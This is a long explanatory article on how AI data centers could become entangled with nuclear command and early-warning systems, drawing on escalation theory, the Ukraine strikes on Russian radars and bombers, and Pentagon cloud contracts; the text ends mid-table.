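# Entanglement of AI compute with military and nuclear command systems

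## AI compute, nuclear command systems and the argument in outline

AI compute is the chips, data centers, power and networks that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Over the past decade, armed forces, intelligence agencies and some of the organizations that look after nuclear weapons have begun to rely on the same companies for computing. Strategists use the word entanglement for links between nuclear and non-nuclear systems through which an attack on one affects, or seems to affect, the other. AI compute could be a new source of such links. A government might attack a rival's data centers only to slow its progress in AI, and the rival might mistake the attack for the start of an assault on its nuclear forces. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory.

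### Training, inference and what a strike would destroy

AI data centers use large numbers of graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once and draw far more power than the general-purpose processors in ordinary data centers. In *Data Center Warfare* (Modern War Institute, June 2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College put a conventional site at upwards of twenty megawatts and noted that AI training can use more than 100,000 GPUs together. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing power in operation, compared with the 800 or so that the city of San Diego draws on average. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that uses satellite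 images and permits. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

These sites are used for training and inference. In a training run, thousands of linked chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust billions of numbers in a model until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or sort images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a training campus is a site used mainly to train such models. Inference often takes place in a cloud region, a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs as a unit and rents out to many customers.

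A trained model is a file of billions of numbers, which its owner can copy to any place with enough suitable chips. Destroying the campus where a company trained a model would therefore eliminate the model only if every copy was stored there. A strike would still stop any training run in progress, destroy work the engineers had not yet saved elsewhere, and delay the next model. It would also remove chips that could have run existing models.

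### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors and communications links that leaders use to detect an attack and direct nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the Pentagon's five functions for it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them from day to day. All five are governed by the rule that the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. These two demands can conflict, because every safeguard against an unauthorized launch could also delay an authorized one.

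The American NC3 system has grown piecemeal since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Messages travel over both commercial and government infrastructure, from ordinary telephone lines to hardened satellites. Much less is public about the Russian and Chinese systems, so accounts of how NC3 works mostly describe American practice.

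Early warning, the first part that matters here, consists of the satellites and radars that detect missile launches and incoming warheads. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the procedure from the first signal. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning crews judge how confident they are that missiles are on their way and report to their commanders. A conference call then brings in increasingly senior people and, if the evidence holds up, the president. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a series of such calls, with the early ones for weighing the warning data, later ones for coordinating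 a response and the last for overseeing the transmission of orders.

About ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles started, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect them in mid-flight. This second detection matters because the American assessment draws on two independent sources using different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A president could still decide before the radar data arrives. To order a launch, the president chooses a prepared option or asks for a new one, and confirms his identity with a code card. The Pentagon center can then broadcast an encrypted order of roughly 150 characters within a minute.

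All this has to happen within the missiles' flight time, which is around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. In a companion note on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to get land-based missiles out of their silos, which leaves two to three minutes at best.

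Those figures apply only to firing the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. A president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stressed that a launch is a possible outcome, not the presumed one. They also pointed out that officers had recognized every past false warning as false before it reached the point of a presidential decision. These included one in 1979, when a test scenario of a Soviet attack entered the live warning system, and one in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced a similar display.

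Chambers and colleagues describe political judgment as one check on false alarms, in which analysts ask whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation. That check filters out errors in a quiet week, but analysts would presumably give a doubtful signal more weight if a foreign power had just blown up a data center. Chambers and colleagues also considered a president who fears that the command system itself is fragile and feels pressure to order strikes while orders can still get through. They rated the probability as low, but this pressure is one reason to believe the American defense officials who, according to the Congressional Research Service, have called an attack on NC3 highly escalatory.

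### Why anyone would attack AI infrastructure

Some motives for attacking data centers have little to do with AI. Data centers are large, expensive and immobile, and they depend on local power, water and cables that an attacker can hit instead. A single strike hurts both the owner and every customer. Vogt and Kollars suggest that an adversary might want to impose costs, signal resolve or disrupt military operations. Their example is from earlier in 2026, when Iranian missile and drone attacks struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets. Under international humanitarian law, however, armed forces may attack a given building only if it is a military objective.

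A different motive is to stop the model that a rival is building. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out a theory based on this motive, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

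They began with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that alone possessed it might develop new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either prospect, they argued, would lead rivals to sabotage the project, and since every government can foresee this, none would dare to seek dominance openly. They offered this partly as a description of a condition the great powers were already approaching, and partly as a policy for keeping that condition stable.

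The means of sabotage form a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to find out what the rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with a training run so that the model turns out worse than its makers expected. The third is open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants. The fourth is physical strikes on data centers, which the three authors thought probably unnecessary. The highest is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists energy infrastructure alongside compute as a target for physical attack. A power station may supply a military base as well as a data center.

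To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advised governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance, allow some transparency into data centers, and build the data centers far from cities. Building them there would spare bystanders, but it would not help the victim of a strike understand its purpose. States also like to put missile fields and test ranges on empty land far from cities.

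Replying to critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguished their proposal from its nuclear namesake, mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Under their scheme, a state would preemptively disrupt a project when it perceives an imminent threat, above all when AI systems in a rival country begin to do AI research with no people involved. They thought this practical because frontier data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They added that the threat of sabotage would deter even if nobody could tell who had carried it out. This is a problem when AI compute is entangled with military systems, because a victim who does not know who attacked will find it hard to work out why. Others, including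 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Refining MAIM*, doubt that the scheme would deter at all.

### The entanglement argument, step by step

The claim that a strike of this sort could start a nuclear crisis extends an argument made about satellites and radars. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, argued that the United States, Russia and China all direct their nuclear forces partly through dual-use assets, which serve both nuclear and conventional operations. (Applied to a data center, "dual-use" usually means civilian and military.) The American AEHF communications satellites, for example, are certified for nuclear use, but Hays notes that in practice they mainly carry conventional traffic.

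In a conventional war, an enemy has ordinary military reasons to attack such an asset. Acton imagined Russia attacking American early-warning systems to help its conventional missiles get past the defenses in Europe. Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing for a nuclear strike. Acton described several ways this could escalate. He thought nuclear threats or conventional strikes deep inside the attacker's territory were more likely than immediate nuclear use.

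Carried over to AI compute, the argument runs as follows.

1. A state's AI compute serves its frontier models and also some part of its military, intelligence or nuclear organizations.
2. A rival attacks that compute, meaning only to slow the state's progress in AI.
3. The attack disables something that the state's strategic forces use, or gives its leaders reason to fear that it has.
4. The leaders know what the attack damaged but not what it was for, and they have little time to find out.
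5. They guard against the worse possibility. They may raise the alert level, disperse missiles, threaten nuclear use, or strike the weapons that could hit their command system next.
6. The rival, which thought of its attack as limited, takes these precautions for preparations to attack and responds to them.

The argument could fail at any of these steps. Steps 1 and 3 concern contracts, cables and software, so research can partly settle them. There is much less evidence about steps 4 and 5, which depend on what frightened people infer in a few hours. Acton's reasoning also may not apply to data centers. Acton was writing about warning satellites, radars and transmitters, which nuclear forces need to work as their planners intend, and it is far from obvious that any data center matters to them in the same way.

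In a hypothetical case, two nuclear powers, Arvia and Borland, have had their navies facing each other for a week in a disputed strait. Arvia's spies report that a Borland company is about to hand its research over to AI systems. At three in the morning, Arvian cruise missiles wreck the substation and cooling plant of the company's training campus, which is on a plain with no town within forty kilometers. An Arvian diplomat delivers a note saying that the strike was aimed only at AI.

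The attack looks different in Borland's capital, because the substation also supplied an early-warning satellite ground station on the army land next door. That station is now running on generators. The company had put some intelligence work on spare chips at the campus, so the analysts who track Arvian submarines have lost their software. One general wrongly believes that the campus also plans routes for nuclear missiles. The note doesn't reassure Borland, because Arvia would have sent the same note before a larger attack. Borland moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Arvian satellites detect the movement within the hour, and Arvia's commanders ask for permission to hunt the launchers.

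### Functional dependence, co-location and perceived entanglement

The analysts' lost software is a case of functional dependence, in which a military or nuclear task fails or gets worse if the AI facility is lost. The degree of dependence varies with how much worse the task gets, for how long, and whether another site can take over. Dependence on a training campus should usually be weak, because finished models are easy to copy and an armed force can run them elsewhere. Dependence on an inference site, where the model runs, could be much stronger, particularly if the site belongs to a classified network, which is a government network cleared for secret or top secret information and cut off from the public internet. Few buildings are likely to have both the clearance and the chips to replace such a site.

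The satellite ground station beside the campus is a case of co-location, which means that AI compute and a military or nuclear facility share a site, whether or not either depends on the other. Maps, leases and satellite photographs can establish co-location fairly reliably, but they are weak evidence of dependence. Neighboring facilities may have no infrastructure in common, or they may share a substation, as in Borland, so that a strike on one does some harm to the other. Even if they are not connected, the victim of a missile that lands between them has to guess which one the attacker meant to hit.

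The general's mistake is perceived entanglement, in which one side believes that a facility supports strategic forces, whether or not it does. Borland's leaders can correct the general by asking the company, though they may not get an answer before dawn. It is harder for them to establish what Arvia believed. If they suspect that Arvia also thought the campus was a missile-planning center, the strike looks like an attempt to damage their nuclear forces, even though it did those forces no harm. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government that classifies what its computers do cannot easily show a rival that a particular building has no nuclear role. A company that advertises its defense contracts can create the same suspicion about a campus that has never done military work.

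## 1991 to 2025: the theory of inadvertent escalation and its critics

The idea that conventional weapons could start a nuclear war by eroding nuclear forces dates from the last decade of the Cold War. The US Navy planned, if war came, to send attack submarines toward the Soviet Arctic coast to hunt Soviet submarines, including those that carried nuclear missiles. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, warned about such operations in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). Missile submarines are usually the part of an arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack, so they support a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each missile submarine the Americans sank would weaken that capability, even if they used conventional torpedoes.

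Posen later explained the worry to the naval writer Dmitry Filipoff in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*. NATO wanted to keep a war conventional for as long as possible. Attacks on Soviet missile submarines would turn the conventional phase into the first phase of an attack on Soviet nuclear forces, and Moscow might use a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off. Supporters of the plan thought it deterred Soviet aggression and kept Soviet attack submarines at home to guard the missile submarines. Posen replied that the existence of the American submarines was enough to keep the Soviet attack submarines at home, so the navy could hold the offensive in reserve. He knew of no thorough search of Soviet archives that would show whether the threat had deterred the Soviet Union.

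The book extends the argument to air and land war in Europe. Posen argues that ordinary conventional operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even when there is no accident and no leader prefers nuclear war. *Pathways to Disaster* (van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, 2023) identifies three causes of this pressure in his work. States struggle to tell an enemy's defensive moves from offensive ones. Armed forces prefer offensive operations and resist civilians who try to restrain them. Leaders get less reliable information as the fighting damages their sensors and communications.

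An incident from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes close to what Posen feared. According to van Hooft and colleagues, American forces enforcing the blockade of Cuba attacked Soviet submarines, and the officers of one, the B-59, thought that an American first strike had begun and nearly used the nuclear weapons on board. This is good evidence that people under attack can wrongly conclude that a first strike has begun, but weaker evidence about heads of government, who usually have more information than the officers of a submerged submarine.

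### Russian and Chinese views, and a war over Taiwan

For decades nearly everyone who wrote about the problem was American, although the theory depends on what people in Moscow and Beijing would think. Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017) tried to fill this gap in *Entanglement*, a Carnegie Endowment volume with chapters by Russian and Chinese specialists. Both teams considered the danger real but reported that most of their colleagues at home did not. Russian strategists tended to assume that any escalation would be deliberate. Chinese experts trusted their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspected that Americans stressed the risk to discredit China's military modernization.

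James Acton, the volume's editor, found this worrying. He argued that leaders who think escalation can only be deliberate will take few precautions in peacetime, and in a war they will interpret an ambiguous attack as deliberate. One could also find it reassuring, since people who do not expect inadvertent escalation may not feel the pressures that the theory describes.

The Chinese chapter gives an example of how this could happen. The United States has stationed a missile defense system called THAAD in South Korea, and says it is there to stop North Korean missiles. Chinese experts believe its real target is China, and have argued that China should be ready to attack the system in a war with the United States. Beijing would regard that strike as understandable and would not expect an American overreaction, but Washington would probably see it as extremely provocative.

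Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) examines a war over Taiwan. Her framework, which Leveringhaus (2017) summarizes in *Article Review 85*, combines the physical threat to nuclear forces with what the target's leaders believe about it. It considers four kinds of target: nuclear weapons, the missiles and submarines that deliver them, the conventional forces that protect them, and the information networks that direct them. In her analysis, an American air and naval campaign could destroy ports that Chinese missile submarines depend on, and American planners could confuse nuclear missiles with conventional ones. But China's long-range land-based missiles would be mostly safe, and China's command system has backups.

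On the physical evidence, then, China would have good reason to be confident that it could retaliate. Talmadge's pessimism comes from the other half of the framework, which concerns what Chinese leaders would believe. They might stop believing in American restraint once the bombing began, and the risk depends on whether they think Washington believes it can find their mobile missiles. Leveringhaus considered this the least developed part of the article, because the evidence came from strategists and retired officers rather than the leaders who would decide. Talmadge's historical case, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, is also open to dispute. She argues that China put nuclear weapons on alert because its leaders expected a Soviet attack, but researchers have not fully explored either country's archives.

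In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied to a later essay of hers. He had earlier put the odds of a nuclear exchange between the two countries "somewhere between nil and zero", and still thought them very small. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel 2019) draws on Chinese-language sources and interviews, and finds that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. That doubt would discourage Chinese leaders from even a limited first use. They might still disperse missiles or raise the alert level, and an American president might misread either move.

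### Acton's three mechanisms

Posen wrote mainly about attacks on weapons. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton focused on the dual-use systems that direct those weapons, and added two mechanisms of escalation to the established one, crisis instability.

Crisis instability arises when a state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it acts soon. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of Russian early-warning radars. These radars watch for American missiles, but they also track objects in space, so they could help Russia shoot down satellites. In a conventional war, the United States might destroy them to protect its own satellites. Moscow would then be less able to detect the disarming strike it already fears. It could disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use, and Washington could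 mistake any of these for preparations to strike first.

This mechanism applies less well to the United States, whose leaders have little reason to think that Russia or China could disarm them. But misinterpreted warning could still affect it. In this mechanism, a state believes its forces will survive but wrongly concludes that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons. In Acton's example, Russia attacks American early-warning systems for conventional reasons. The satellites in those systems also help protect the American homeland against a small nuclear attack, so Washington could think that Russia was preparing to launch one. Some experts in China have argued for destroying these satellites in a conventional war, according to the Chinese chapter of *Entanglement*.

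The third mechanism, the damage-limitation window, arises from a less publicized part of American strategy. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons before launch and intercept any missiles that were launched. This requires sensors that can find mobile launchers and radars that can guide interceptors. American radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska, for example, both warn of attack and support missile defense. *Entanglement* presents a Russian assessment that Russia could strike these radars with conventional weapons. If it did, American leaders might fear losing the ability to limit damage in a later nuclear war, even if they did not expect one immediately. They would then have a reason to act while they still could, perhaps by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia.

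Acton later added a preface to the article because some readers had taken this to mean that such operations would work. He thinks the operations would almost certainly fail and that Russia and China can count on their ability to retaliate. He argues that American leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because politicians may not understand how poor it is. The mechanism therefore deserves less weight the better presidents understand their own war plans.

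In *For Better or for Worse* (2019) Acton named four trends that were making all this more likely:

1. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision conventional weapons were becoming a greater threat to command and warning systems.
2. The American nuclear command system, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones, relied increasingly on dual-use assets.
3. Cost cutting after the Cold War had removed backups from the American system. Too little is public about Russia and China to say whether they had done the same.
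4. All three countries were developing plans for conventional war that included attacks on the enemy's command and warning systems.

The trends can reinforce one another. Long-range gliding missiles with conventional warheads are hard for ground radars to detect, but satellites can spot the launch. If the United States deployed such missiles, Russian warning satellites would gain a conventional role they might not have had before, and American commanders would have a new reason to attack those satellites. Acton calls this an incidental attack, meaning one that is intended to weaken conventional operations but also damages nuclear command. An attack on a data center intended only to slow an AI program would fit the pattern if the data center also had a nuclear role.

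### What governments have said they would do

Governments can try to prevent such attacks by announcing in advance how they might respond. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy, the first Trump administration threatened that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Acton considered the threat disproportionate and thought adversaries might dismiss it as a bluff. The Biden administration did not repeat the threat, but did not rule out a nuclear response either.

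Russia published a similar condition in 2020. Bahney and Péczeli's study for US Strategic Command, *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, describes it as a threat to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks critical government or military sites that make nuclear retaliation possible. Because the condition depends on how the attack affects Russia's ability to respond, an attacker with another purpose could meet it without knowing.

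Moscow revised the doctrine in November 2024. The new version allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty, according to USCC's *The Kremlin’s Nuclear Rhetoric Failed*, a Ukrainian analysis. It also allows one when there is reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing the Russian border. This wording gives the government wide discretion to decide whether an attack has crossed the line, and an attacker cannot be sure in advance what it will decide.

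### Is "use it or lose it" a false dilemma?

*Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) is the most thorough critique of the theory. Kroenig and Massa complained that the theory's supporters write vaguely of spirals and pressures and seldom explain why a leader would decide to launch. The only explanation they could find was "use it or lose it", the idea that a state about to lose its nuclear weapons would fire them first.

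Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma, because leaders nearly always have other choices. They can surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea, move mobile missiles or make nuclear threats. Launching is almost always worse, because an enemy with a secure second-strike capability would respond with the nuclear attack that the state feared. A small nuclear strike meant as a warning would not solve the problem, because it works only if the enemy fears that more will follow, and a state about to lose its arsenal cannot credibly threaten more.

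They also asked American readers to imagine themselves as the target. Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near the United States, and nobody in Washington proposes to respond with a nuclear strike. There may not be time for one anyway. If a radar detects a bomber 100 kilometers away, flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour, the defenders have six minutes to identify it, reach their leaders, decide and launch. This argument is persuasive for approaching aircraft, but less helpful when an attack has already destroyed a radar or a satellite and leaders have hours to consider what it meant.

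Kroenig and Massa argue that entanglement might even make war less likely. An enemy planning a disarming strike has more targets to destroy if nuclear missiles are mixed in with conventional ones, and an enemy that believes the theory of inadvertent escalation will avoid dual-use targets. Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States can keep targeting such systems with little fear of nuclear escalation. But part of the stability they describe depends on attackers fearing escalation, so it would weaken if everyone followed their advice.

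Their historical evidence comes from three settings. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons while American leaders were making nuclear threats, but Moscow did not escalate. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, perhaps more completely than any other in modern warfare, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India bombed Pakistani forces in 1999 with Mirage 2000 aircraft, which are also part of its nuclear force, and both countries used nuclear-capable aircraft in 2019. Neither country mistook the other's planes for the start of a nuclear attack.

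These cases show convincingly that dual-use aircraft do not by themselves frighten governments into nuclear war. They are much weaker evidence about command systems, because only the Iraqi case involved a systematic attack on one, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledged that no one has ever blinded the command system of a nuclear-armed state, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large war against each other. Bahney and Péczeli accepted their point about dual-use weapons and were not much worried about shared bases either. They saw the main danger in attacks on dual-use command and warning systems. Such attacks can look attractive early in a crisis because they kill few people and the public may never notice them. If AI compute is relevant to this debate, it belongs in the same category as those systems.

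The historical record may also contain more relevant evidence than Kroenig and Massa suggest. Acton and Blanchette (2019), in *The United States’ Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled*, argued that new evidence from the 1973 Yom Kippur War showed how entanglement could lead to an escalation spiral. That war did not end in nuclear use, so it supports the claim that entanglement can increase danger, but not that it leads to nuclear launches.

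Much of the disagreement is about what counts as escalation. Kroenig and Massa find alerts, dispersal and nuclear threats reassuring because they are alternatives to launching. Acton and colleagues think an attack on a dual-use system would likely lead to these same steps, and they are alarmed because the other side may respond to them. Both can be right. In one of the Carnegie scenarios, Russia loses its warning satellites and begins the sequence for launching its land-based missiles, but waits for radar confirmation before firing. Russia would not have launched, as Kroenig and Massa would correctly say, but it would have come much closer to launching on a false alarm. They themselves thought it plausible that hasty alerts could increase the risk of a nuclear accident, and said this deserved further study.

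### A worked launch threshold

A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much launching can differ from lesser steps. Suppose a government has signs of a disarming attack but is unsure whether they are real. The table assigns a loss to each choice on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome.

| Choice | Loss if a disarming attack is coming | Loss if no attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
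| Wait | 100 | 5 |
| Launch, when going first does not help | 90 | 90 |
| Launch, when going first blunts the attack | 60 | 90 |
| Disperse missiles and raise the alert | 80 | 8 |

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. The expected loss from waiting is 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 95*p*. If the loss from launching is 90 whether or not the attack is real, launching is the better choice only when 5 + 95*p* is greater than 90, so *p* must be above 85/95, or about 0.89.

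Now suppose that launching first destroys some of the enemy's weapons and cuts the loss in a real attack to 60. The expected loss from launching becomes 60*p* + 90(1 − *p*), or 90 − 30*p*. This is lower than the loss from waiting when *p* exceeds 85/125, or 0.68. The threshold has fallen by about a quarter only because the government believes that going first helps. Kroenig and Massa would object that it hardly helps against an enemy with a secure second-strike capability. Acton would reply that leaders may still believe it does, which is enough to lower the threshold.

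The expected loss from dispersing missiles is 80*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 + 72*p*, which is lower than the expected loss from waiting once *p* exceeds 3/23, about 0.13. A precaution that does little harm when the alarm is false does not need much evidence to justify it.

An attack on a warning system changes *p* itself. Suppose the government had put the chance of a disarming attack at 1 percent, and considers the loss of its radars 20 times as likely if such an attack is coming as if it is not. Losing the radars then raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 percent. On these figures, the government should disperse its missiles, but the probability is still far too low to justify launching them. If it does disperse them, its rival sees missiles leaving their garrisons and has to make a similar calculation.

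The arithmetic leaves out a lot. Leaders may not think in probabilities, and a single warning shot would have different consequences from a full launch. Still, it suggests looking for lesser steps rather than nuclear use when testing the theory against real events, because the lesser steps should come much sooner and more often.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Two Ukrainian operations have come closer to testing the theory than anything in the Cold War. In May 2023, van Hooft and colleagues warned that damage to Russia's command and warning systems could lead Moscow to misread NATO's intentions. A year later, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar stations used to detect nuclear missiles.

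The first attack, on May 22, 2024, hit Armavir, east of Crimea. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reported that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars there. A second attack targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory. The images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. American officials disputed this and told Kyiv they were concerned.

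The Ukrainian explanation is physically plausible for only one of the stations. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), Acton argued that Armavir could probably detect some of the ballistic missiles the United States had supplied to Ukraine, but only over a small area that included Crimea. Attacking it might therefore have been the kind of incidental attack he had predicted, with a modest military benefit. Orsk was too far away to help Russia in the war.

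Russia had other radars, so its warning system probably still worked fairly well. Acton was more concerned that Moscow might expect further attacks, or suspect that Washington had ordered the earlier ones to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, did speculate publicly that the United States had known about the attacks or even directed them. Acton still thought nuclear use was unlikely. If Russia escalated at all, he expected it to make threats or raise its alert level. In early June a Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response", but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

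On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear forces themselves. In Operation Spiderweb, its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near five long-range bomber bases, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft, while analysts at the defense publisher Jane's confirmed that it had destroyed or badly damaged at least 22. The motive was again conventional. Russia had been using the bombers to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes the operation as partly retaliation for those strikes.

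*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* emphasizes that Russia's declared nuclear threshold did not stop Ukraine from attacking. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, explained why in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The attack did not threaten Russia's sovereignty or territory, and it did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, because bombers have "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2025) concluded more broadly that such attacks in a local conventional war will not bring a nuclear response from Moscow.

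The evidence favors Kroenig and Massa on the question they asked. A nuclear power lost part of its warning system and later part of its bomber force, and both times it responded without using nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up with a disarming strike, so Moscow had little reason to raise its estimate of *p* unless it thought the Americans were behind the attacks. Moscow also had time to think. In a direct war with the United States, it might face the threat of a disarming strike and have no such time. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warned Kyiv against assuming that attacks on missile or submarine bases would also stay below Moscow's threshold. Russia depends on those forces for retaliation far more than it does on bombers.

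## 2013 to 2025: defense and intelligence work moves to commercial clouds

Data centers are harder to classify as military or civilian than the Russian radars and bombers that Ukraine attacked, because American intelligence agencies and armed forces have spent more than a decade moving their computing to companies that also serve the public. The outlines of the contracts are public, but the locations of the buildings where the work is done usually aren't.

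### From one supplier to several

In January 2013 the CIA chose Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, for a contract worth $600 million. IBM and other long-standing government contractors had seemed more likely to win, according to *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013). IBM protested that the CIA had not evaluated its bid properly, and the Government Accountability Office, which reviews such disputes, partly agreed. Amazon bid again while also going to court, and eventually kept the contract.

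Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) describes a common cloud that the CIA was buying for the American intelligence community. From the summer of 2014, all 17 agencies would be able to order computing and analysis tools from the CIA and the National Security Agency, and pay only for what they used. Officials also hoped that a common system would help the agencies share information and avoid gaps like those that preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001. But a failure of the common cloud could affect many agencies at once, whereas a failure in one agency's own computers had presumably affected mostly that agency.

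The CIA planned to award its next cloud contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise, to several suppliers. Levinson, in *CIA’s Next Cloud Contract May Be Worth $10B*, reported that the agency had estimated the contract's value in the "tens of billions" of dollars. According to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*, Google confirmed that it had won a place on the contract, but Amazon would not say whether it had.

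The Pentagon took longer. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft alone a contract worth up to $10 billion, known as JEDI. Amazon and Oracle challenged the award, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled the contract because of the delays (TechRadar, *Pentagon awards $9bn cloud contract to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft*, 2022). In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that JWCC would give military personnel access to unclassified, secret and top secret data.

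The $9 billion usually quoted for JWCC is a ceiling over five and a half years, and the companies earn money only when part of the military places an order. Customers can buy computing power, storage, networks and data analysis, according to Edwards (2022). They can also buy "tactical edge" devices, which run cloud software close to the fighting. The program's manager told a conference that the Pentagon had placed more than 200 orders by mid-2026 (AFCEA, *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*).

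In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, asked for offers on the latest successor, a larger ten-year contract with a ceiling of $21.6 billion. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reported that only very large American cloud companies could bid and that offers were due on October 6. The requirements include AI tools, and services that still work where communications are poor or an enemy is disrupting them. DISA's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026) outlines two further contracts, which would bring in software companies and smaller providers.

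Using several suppliers should make the armed forces less dependent on any one site. The Department of the Navy (2026) gave reduced reliance on single points of failure as one reason for ordering from all the JWCC companies. But using several suppliers also means that more companies' data centers might hold military work, so a rival has more buildings it could suspect of holding it.

### How the Pentagon keeps its data apart

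Cloud providers must meet security rules that depend on how sensitive the data is. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts data into four "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Level | Information | Who may use the service | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified and not very sensitive, including material for public release | Anyone, including the public | No citizenship rule |
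| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified, including data that directly supports military operations | Mostly governments in the United States and their contractors | US citizens, nationals or "US persons" |
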